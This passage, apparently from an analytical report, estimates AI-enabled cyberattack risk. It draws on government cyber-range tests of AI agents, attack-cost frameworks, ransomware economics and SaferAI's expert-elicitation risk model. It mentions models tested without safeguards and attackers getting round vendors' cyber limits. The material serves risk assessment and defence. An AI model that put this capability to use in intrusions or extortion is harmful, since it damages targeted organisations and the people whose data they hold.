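| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six is not statistically significant. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower for the first time, which makes a real improvement more likely.

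These intervals cover only the random variation between repeated runs on one network. They don't measure how the same agent's results would differ at another company, which is probably a larger source of uncertainty. About 90 runs would narrow the interval around 60% to roughly ten points either way. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so 90 runs would cost about $15,000, which a government institute can surely afford. Adding new networks would be harder, since Zero Energy alone took five months to build.

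### A network with better security

Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated security software. The agent had no login details and needed to gain control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. AISI expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026.

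GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50. A hobbyist's $1,000 would pay for five median GPT-6.2 Astra runs, so even the weakest attackers could afford to use it.

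GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had been the best model on The Last Ones a few months earlier. So a high score on a weakly defended network doesn't mean that a model can attack a well-secured one, and an estimate for attacks on small firms can't simply be applied to large companies.

The security company Irregular also found a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It tested them on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. This makes it less likely that the Zero Energy result was peculiar to one network. The results also show that the model isn't a reliable attacker everywhere, despite its perfect record on that network.

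Part of the Zero Energy result came from a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. They still had no passwords, but they skipped part of the attack. AISI plans to fix this and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection but had no security team to respond. The lack of a human response probably matters more than any other difference between these tests and a real attack. A company that spots an intruder can disconnect the affected machines and reset passwords, and an agent that has spent ten hours breaking in might have to start again. A faster attack gives the company less time to respond. A median GPT-6.2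 Astra run that began on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning, when many small firms have nobody watching for intruders.

Other differences made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, though most organisations now rely on them. The lack of real users could make an attack easier or harder, because staff might notice something odd but might also give away a password.

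Some design choices may have made the test harder than a real attack. AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may also be better protected than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. But he warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

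Tests on live networks avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* compares AI agents with ten professional testers on Stanford University's computer science network. The professionals had ten hours to find and exploit weaknesses, starting with a student's level of access, and the researchers then tested the agents under the same conditions. The comparison used real, untidy systems, but finding weaknesses is only part of an attack, and the network's owner had agreed to the test.

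### Choosing a number for one attacker

The completion rates in RAND's trial are out of date for attackers who use agents, because agents have since solved the same challenges cheaply and with little guidance. The trial is still useful for other parts of a risk model, because it suggests that AI encourages beginners to start and provides rare evidence of how refusals slow people down.

The success rates on AISI's ranges are more current, but they cover only the middle of an attack. The Last Ones, for example, fixes how the attacker gets in and ends before any ransom demand. Anterola and colleagues use it as a stand-in for attack success in their harm estimate, but warn that it doesn't directly measure success in real cybercrime.

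In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a company, a 60% chance of then reaching the important data on an undefended network, a 50% chance of avoiding the defenders and a 25% chance of getting paid. Multiplying these gives a 0.75% chance of a profitable attack. Someone who used the 60% for the whole attack would overstate its chance of success by a factor of 80. Replacing the 60% with the ends of its confidence interval gives a chance of profit between about 0.3% and 1.1%.

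The right figure also depends on which model the attacker can use. AISI tested the Astra models without OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and users need separate vetting for its cyber functions. An individual would have to get round those limits, use an older model or run an open-weight one. On the ranges, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones in July. If that gap held, they would match the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

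For a model of an individual attacker in December 2026, 60% is a reasonable central estimate for the middle of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, with a range at least as wide as 26% to 88%. The 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is better treated as a warning about 2027, when Haigh expects open models with similar abilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model that strong should use its own results without safeguards, then estimate separately how many attackers the safeguards would stop.

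None of these tests measured what a beginner can do with an agent against a company that is actively defending itself. RAND could repeat its trial with agents instead of chatbots, but it would need harder challenges, since an agent now solves the old ones in less than an hour. It would also need people defending the network, which Sperisen and colleagues expect would make the trial much more complex and expensive.

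## When a large company becomes worth attacking

A criminal who could break into a large company may still leave it alone if the attack would cost more than it is likely to earn. AI can change that decision by making attempts cheaper, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. So a risk model needs to estimate what attacks cost as well as how often they work.

### What each step costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. The Google DeepMind team combined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks with databases of past incidents. From these they picked seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through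 flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about (zero-days). They split each kind into seven phases, from researching the victim to achieving the attacker's goal.

To find the expensive phases, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including NotPetya and the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced that work at $500,000 a year and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. But the costly phases aren't always where most attackers fail. Researching a victim may take weeks and nearly always succeed, while a phone call to trick an employee costs almost nothing and usually fails.

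Preparing the malware or exploit was the most expensive phase on average, at 36% of the total, or about five months of one expert's time. Researching the victim took 19%, and installing the malware only 3%. These shares limit how much AI can save. A model that did all the installation for free would cut the cost of an average attack by 3%. AI that helped only with preparation and research would have to remove about 90% of the work in both to halve the total.

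The shares may not apply to ordinary extortion. The 13 attacks include Stuxnet and other state operations, and an extortionist can often rent malware or buy access instead of spending months writing the malware or breaking in.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose cost as their measure because defenders can't tell from a high test score where to spend money. They compare their method to measuring inflation because it tracks the price of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, and updates the basket as attackers change their methods. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges.

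Google DeepMind still used the method in November 2025. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers reviewed more than ten high-impact attacks with experts, estimating the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could automate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest original challenges, up from six for the previous generation, but none of 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold but not the capability threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Someone still has to judge by what percentage a model that solves 11 of 12 challenges would lower the cost of an attack, and an attacker's choice of victim depends on that percentage.

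### The attacker's decision

In the simplest model, an attacker who only wants money goes ahead when:

**chance of success × expected payment > cost of the attempt**

Success here means the attacker gets paid. In an invented example, an attempt on a small firm costs $2,000 and has a 5% chance of earning $50,000. An attempt on a large company costs $15,000 and has a 0.5% chance of earning $2 million. AI then halves both costs.

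| | Small firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment per attempt | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Profit at the original cost | $500 | −$5,000 |
| Profit at half the cost | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Expected payment per dollar spent, at half the cost | $2.50 | $1.33 |

At first, only the small firm is worth attacking. Attacking the large company becomes profitable once the cost of an attempt falls by more than a third, but even at half the cost, small firms return more per dollar. An attacker with $15,000 worth of time and money could make 15 attempts on small firms for an expected profit of $22,500, or two attempts on large companies for an expected profit of $5,000. An attacker short of time may therefore keep attacking small firms.

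Large companies would give a better return per dollar than small firms if AI cut the cost of attacking a large company below $4,000 while attacking a small firm still cost $1,000, or if it raised the chance of success against a large company from 0.5% to about 0.95%. An attacker who could handle only ten attempts a year, perhaps because negotiations take so long, would also earn more from large companies. If agents did nearly all the work, the attacker would have time to go after both.

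Luck matters too, especially for individuals. An individual with OC2's $10,000 budget can afford one attempt on the large company at the reduced price, with a 99.5% chance of losing the money. The same budget buys ten attempts on small firms and a 40% chance of at least one payment. An OC3 group with $1 million could make 133 attempts on large companies, with about a 49% chance of at least one payment. Cheaper attacks might therefore draw well-funded gangs to large companies before they draw individuals.

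However, attackers can start without choosing a victim or committing the whole cost in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis calls ransomware attackers "highly opportunistic" because they exploit whatever weaknesses they come across. An attacker who scans widely may discover only afterwards that one of the victims is a large company. The money already spent then has no bearing on whether to continue. If finishing the attack would cost another $3,000, a 0.15% chance of a $2 million payment is enough to justify it. I expect many individuals to reach large companies this way.

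### Costs that fall without AI

Attackers can also buy access to a company's network instead of breaking in themselves. Basic access sold for under $500 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about $1,427 in early 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026). Administrator access to a company's Windows network averaged about $8,000, which is most of an OC2 budget. These averages cover victims of all sizes, so access to a large company may cost more.

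A gang can also spread one large cost over many victims. In 2021 the CL0P gang used a zero-day in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that the exploit cost a few hundred thousand dollars and that about 25% of the victims paid, earning CL0P tens of millions. At $300,000, the exploit cost at most $3,000 per victim. No individual on an OC2 budget could have afforded it, but if AI cut the cost of finding such a flaw to $10,000, one person could try a similar campaign. However, Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, thinks these campaigns have become less profitable.

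Researchers disagree about how far attack costs could fall. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype whose AI model costs about $0.70 per attack, and argues that victims once too small to be worth the effort will become profitable. In the example too, a firm with a 5% chance of paying $30,000 would become worth attacking if the cost of the attack fell from $2,000 to $1,000. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against assuming that the price of a working attack will fall to the cost of running the model. The warning seems right for extortion, since the $0.70 doesn't cover negotiating with the victim or laundering the money.

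### What victims pay

A smaller share of victims now pay, which reduces what attackers gain from cheaper attacks. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, down from 36% two years earlier. If the size of payments had stayed the same, this drop would have cut the expected income from each completed attack almost in half, and attackers' costs would have had to fall by the same proportion to keep their return per dollar unchanged.

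Other sources give different rates, mainly because they count different victims. The later Coveware figures come from Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), and the Chainalysis rate comes from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The highest rate comes from a survey by the security company Sophos (2026).

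| Source and period | Victims counted | Share that paid | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, April–June 2026 | Its own cases | 19% | Median payment $150,000; average $1.88 million |
| Coveware, July–September 2026 | Its own cases | Under 25% | Median payment $400,000; average just over $1 million |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Ransomware victims | 28% | Median payment $59,556 |
| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% | Median demand $698,000 |

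A model of expected harm should use the average payment, because rare large payments make up much of the total. In Coveware's second-quarter data, 19% of the $1.88 million average is about $357,000 per case, while using the median would give only $28,500. The average is volatile, so it would be safer to average over several quarters. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the second-quarter jump largely to a few big payments, many of them from law firms to a group called Silent Ransom. For an individual attacker who expects to be paid only once or twice, the median is a better guide to the likely payment.

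The attacker may not keep the whole payment either. Affiliates of ransomware gangs usually get 70% to 80%, and one gang, The Gentlemen, offers 90%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). In the invented example, an affiliate attacking the large company at half the original cost would lose $500 per attempt with a 70% share and make $1,500 with a 90% share.

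Coveware's cases partly fit the example. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies, which pay less but more often, and expensive, targeted attacks on large ones. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% in the first. We'd expect this rise if large companies were becoming cheaper to attack, but it covers only one quarter, and Coveware says its cases aren't representative.

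The number of employees is also a poor guide to what a victim would pay. A law firm may be fairly small and still hold files that its clients would pay millions to keep private. In an open letter to senior partners, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that the partner and their laptop can be "the entire attack chain". If so, an AI model's high score on a simulated company network is weak evidence of the risk to law firms, and its ability to help attackers impersonate someone on the phone might matter more.

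Ransomware attackers' total income has barely grown. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024. News reports describe an 8% fall because they compare the first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. If attackers were still making a profit, their costs per attack had probably fallen too. AI may have contributed, but so might cheaper access and the shift from encrypting data to stealing it, which is quicker. Some of the claimed attacks may also never have happened.

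### Setting the ransom

Game theory helps explain why so many victims refuse to pay. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) describes how researchers adapted economists' models of kidnapping for ransom to ransomware. In a simple version, a victim should pay if the ransom is less than the loss multiplied by the chance that paying prevents it. Suppose a company would lose $4 million without its files, and there is an 80% chance that the attacker's key will work. The company should pay up to $3.2 million. If backups reduced the loss to $500,000, it should pay no more than $400,000.

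A victim who pays to keep stolen data private has to trust the attacker to delete it, despite good reason not to. Police found that the LockBit gang had kept data it had promised to delete. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, and the gang later tried to extort MIP's clients, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). If a victim thinks paying has only a 10% chance of preventing a $4 million loss, it should again refuse to pay more than $400,000. In the second quarter of 2026, just 15% of Coveware's clients who faced only data theft paid.

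Refusing to pay can still be expensive. Coveware by Veeam describes two casino companies that were attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. Nobody knows what the first company would have lost by refusing, but if it was also $100 million, paying was worthwhile as long as it prevented more than 15% of that loss.

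Real attackers and victims have to guess at most of these numbers. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) models a game in which each side lacks information about the other, and finds that whether backups are worth having depends on their cost. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examines how far widespread backups across an industry would deter attackers. Each company pays for its own backups but shares the deterrent effect with its competitors, so companies left to themselves may well buy too few.

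The attacker, in turn, has to guess the most that a victim would pay. Suppose half of all victims would pay up to $200,000 and the other half up to $1 million. Demanding $200,000 from everyone earns $200,000 per victim, and demanding $1 million earns an average of $500,000. An attacker who knew each victim's limit could earn an average of $600,000. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, criticise earlier studies for overlooking the importance of keeping this limit secret. AI can help an attacker work out the limit from stolen financial records, as it did for the extortionist in Anthropic's report. In the example above, though, knowing every victim's limit adds only 20% to the attacker's income. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted also expected modest gains, since payments depend mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance.

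Insurance can raise the largest ransom a company would agree to. A company that would pay $400,000 of its own money might agree to a $2 million ransom if its insurer covered 80% of ransoms but none of its other losses. If the insurer covered 80% of both, the company's limit would go back to $400,000. So the effect of insurance on ransoms depends on what the policies cover, as well as how many companies are insured.

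### Defenders with AI

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI also makes it cheaper for defenders to understand code, reproduce flaws and draft fixes. In the example, attacking the large company at half the original cost stops being profitable if better defences cut the chance of success from 0.5% to below 0.375%, a reduction of just over a quarter. Fixes lower that chance only if companies install them.

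Companies won't all benefit equally from AI defences. Sophos found that 46% of organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250. If large companies also adopt AI defences first, attackers will have another reason to keep attacking small ones.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes a skilled, profit-seeking attacker limited mainly by human labour, and argues that failed attempts will do little to deter this attacker. That is convincing when an attempt costs a few dollars, but an attacker paying $7,500 per attempt would care a great deal about failures. Defences that force attackers into expensive attempts would therefore still be useful.

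### Fame, destruction and prison

Some attackers want more than money. Attackers working alone or in small groups, whom Coveware by Veeam calls "lone wolves", made up 17% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first. Their motives can include "clout or hacktivism". In the example, someone who valued the fame of hacking a large company at $1 million would break even at the original cost of $15,000, without help from AI. Established gangs care about status too. When the ShinyHunters group reportedly hacked its rival CL0P in September 2026, it demanded a public apology as well as money.

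The payment figures don't help predict the behaviour of attackers who only want to cause damage, and refusing to pay doesn't make a company a less attractive target to them. A risk model needs a separate estimate of how many people are willing to cause mass damage, and this estimate matters most for worms.

Fear of prison makes attacking a company less attractive. Police arrested several suspected extortionists in September 2026, one of them 24 years old, and three people connected with another gang, including a suspected operator aged 16. Nord Security suggests that earlier police operations reduced ransomware activity during 2025, but the number of attacks in the third quarter of 2026 was 50% higher than a year before. The threat of prison probably deters some attackers much more than others, and some may be too young or too confident to think much about it.

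AI may not reduce the risk of arrest for attackers who do worry about it. Suppose an attacker would give up $500,000 to avoid prison and thinks that attacking the large company carries a 1% chance of prison. That risk accounts for $5,000 of the $15,000 cost in the example. If AI halved only the other $10,000, the total cost would fall to $10,000, and the attack would just break even.

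## SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

The examples of attackers' costs and profits used invented numbers. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a group led by the nonprofit SaferAI, published the most detailed attempt so far to replace such numbers with evidence and expert judgement. They modelled nine kinds of attack, estimating the yearly damage from each without AI and then how AI would change it. AI available in late 2025 raised the estimate for seven of the nine, but there was no clear sign that it helped criminal groups move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones. The model's structure is more trustworthy than these results, because a language model produced most of the estimates of AI's effect.

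In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that they want developers to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Such a claim is much easier to disprove than a claim that risk will rise "significantly". Google DeepMind's method focuses on the cost of each step in an attack, while SaferAI's focuses mostly on how likely each step is to succeed. SaferAI's approach should be easier to apply to risks other than cyberattacks.

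### Choosing the attacks

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues took the attackers from RAND's scale and sorted the US and UK governments' lists of critical sectors into four kinds of target. For the methods, they started from Google DeepMind's list of common attacks. Because entries such as phishing are only one step in an attack, they worked with cybersecurity experts to turn the list into complete attacks. They kept combinations that were common in the past, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, and dropped near-duplicates.

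| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice | Higher (the largest increase) |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords and selling them | Higher |
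| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware with double extortion | Higher |
| OC3 | Large company | Ransomware with double extortion | Lower |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage of control systems | Higher |
| OC4 | Major electricity company | Sabotage of control systems | Higher |
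| OC5 | Large defence contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

Only the OC1 and OC2 scenarios cover individuals or groups of up to about three people. Murray and colleagues list past cases for data theft at OC2, including the extortion of PowerSchool, which a 19-year-old admitted. PowerSchool supplies software to schools, so one person with modest resources breached a company that many other organisations depend on.

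### Combining the steps

Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps using the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting in, gaining wider permissions and copying data out. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Where a tactic can involve several techniques, they combine them using one of three rules.

Suppose one technique works 50% of the time and another works 30% of the time, independently of each other:

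- **AND** means that the attacker needs both, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%.
- **OR** means that either is enough and the attacker can try both, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 65%.
- **CHOICE** means that either is enough but the attacker can try only one. The chance is 50% for an attacker who always picks the better technique, and 40% for one who picks at random.

The rule used affects how much AI seems to help. If AI raises the weaker technique's chance of success from 30% to 45%, the overall chance under OR rises from 65% to 72.5%. Under CHOICE, an attacker who always picks the better technique gains nothing.

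Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The network specifies how likely each value of a quantity is, given the values of the quantities it depends on. The arrows start from an AI model's benchmark scores and lead to the number of attackers, the number of attempts they make, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage.

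The network accounts for one AI model helping with many steps at once. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an attack has five steps that each succeed 50% of the time with the weak model and 90% of the time with the strong one. The whole attack succeeds 3% of the time with the weak model and 59% of the time with the strong one, or 31% on average. Using the average of 70% for each step would give only 17%.

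The experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. The network can use these estimates to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but they aren't enough to answer some other questions about the steps, such as how likely an attacker who failed at one would have been to succeed at another.

### Ten gangs and small companies

The appendices give the full ransomware model for small companies. The attackers are ten-person OC3 groups that use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, then steal and encrypt the victim's data.

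Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated one from assumptions. They assumed that eight ransomware gangs had a total of 700 affiliates, and that about 200 of these were ten-person groups. They estimated that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a 90% interval from one to 40.

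The figure for double extortion is especially doubtful. Other sources that Murray and colleagues cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those attackers may not have encrypted anything. If 90% of the groups used double extortion, that would be about 21 groups instead of ten, and expected harm would double even before accounting for AI.

Murray and colleagues settled on 200 attempts per group a year, with an interval from 75 to 500, as a compromise between three estimates. The first, 150 a year, is based on the working time an attack takes. Half of all attacks fail after about a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days, which averages 4.25 days. They rounded this up to five. Six people could then make six attempts a week, which they halved to allow for delays and coordination. The other two estimates were 350 a year, based on past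 successes, and 400, based on the income needed to keep a group together.

Murray and colleagues assume that preparation always succeeds, which leaves nine technical steps that can fail. Running malicious code on the victim's computers is the hardest, with a 50% chance of success. Getting in has a 60% chance, moving between machines 65%, gaining wider permissions 70% and encrypting the files 80%. The other four steps each have an 85% or 90% chance. Together, these give the attack a 6.4% chance of working.

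A successful attack costs the victim an estimated $650,000 in recovery. Murray and colleagues also assume that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. Rounding the total to $0.8 million, expected harm is:

**10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year**

SaferAI checked the model by comparing its implied ransom income with real payments. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $210,000 per person before costs. If all of the estimated 3,000 people working as affiliates earned that much, total ransom income would be about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis first counted for 2024. This is reassuring about the attackers' side of the model, but it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage. Those costs come from a Sophos survey that asked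 organisations about their most significant ransomware attack, so they may be too high for a typical one.

Payment rates have fallen since then, but this has little effect on the damage. In Coveware's cases from April to June 2026, 19% of victims paid. If that share paid instead of 30%, and the average ransom stayed the same, damage per successful attack would fall by only about 7%, though a criminal's profit could drop by a third.

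### Turning benchmark scores into risk

Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has about 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no good measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

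Murray and colleagues linked each factor in the ransomware model to one of the benchmarks. They used BountyBench to estimate the factors for getting in, running code and gaining permissions, and the numbers of attackers and attempts. They used Cybench for moving between machines, encryption, extortion and damage. Some of these links are weak, and the researchers say the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

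Experts had to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. In the best result available on BountyBench, an AI solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks from 1 upward for as long as the total stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated this AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

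This rule could make the risk estimate too high or too low. The AI gets credit for 12 tasks it failed, but experts never consider the three hardest tasks it solved. If a step in a real attack needs the skills tested by the 41st task, the rule would understate how much AI helps.

The next step was to find the hardest task within that limit among those the estimators had considered. The human experts considered only five tasks per benchmark, and the one used to represent current AI on BountyBench involved a program called LibreChat. This task is ranked 13th in one part of the appendix and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task is above the limit of 14, and the human estimates for "current" AI were based on a stronger model than the rule allows. A developer reusing this method should report which tasks a model solved and ask experts to base their estimates on that particular mix, rather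 than on an imaginary model that fits the ranking.

### Two rounds of estimates

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then gave their final estimates on their own. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert made 50 sets of estimates per round. To limit the work, Murray and colleagues skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

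The experts' discussions show what might limit attackers once AI has made the technical work easier. Some experts thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business was being accepted by a gang, since one gang had asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang, though victims might not take an unknown group seriously. The experts expected AI to save a lot of time on finding and exploiting flaws, but some doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

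The experts disagreed most about steps far from the benchmarks' subject matter, such as extortion. They found it hard to judge from hacking exercises whether an AI that is good at hacking would also negotiate well. Their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts, and of the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no obvious limit.

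An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain. To test whether the experts' ranges reflected this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their answers from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline and may have overlooked it. With only nine experts, one or two misunderstandings could noticeably change the result.

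To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each range. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

**average = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

If the limits were 1 and 40 groups and the most likely number were 10, the average would be 13.5. The average is higher than the most likely number because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

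They then used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the values and repeating this many times. Each round took all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 40 with a 40% success rate. The first expects one success and the second expects 16, an average of 8.5. Averaging their attack numbers and success rates separately would give 25 attacks at 25%, or only about six successes.

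### Simulated experts

The nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios, and also for the ransomware scenario as a comparison. One human expert checked all the values for implausible estimates.

On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these estimates, so if a simulated expert put all three at half the human level, expected harm would be one eighth as large. The human experts predicted much larger increases from AI, more than ten times as large in some comparisons.

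The instructions to the simulated experts may explain some of this. Claude was told that one of the five, a specialist in defending networks, had a bias towards "Conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and that another was "Risk-averse". The five also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they were all the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

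The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks. This is illogical, because they had been told that the more capable AI could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model simulating the experts may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the researchers had, or that each task's relevance to the attack step influenced its estimates.

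Murray and colleagues defend relying on judgement by pointing out that nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies with and without AI, and that trials can test only existing models. They also note that the nuclear industry uses expert estimates where data is scarce. These are good reasons to ask human experts, but they don't show that a simulated expert is an adequate replacement, nor can a comparison on one of the nine scenarios. Human experts should next judge one of the scenarios about individuals, since the scenario in the human study was about a ten-person group.

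### What AI changes

The table compares the baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies with the simulated experts' most likely values. The last column assumes an AI that can solve nearly all the tasks in both benchmarks. Each total is simply the product of the values above it.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Benchmarks nearly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
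| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
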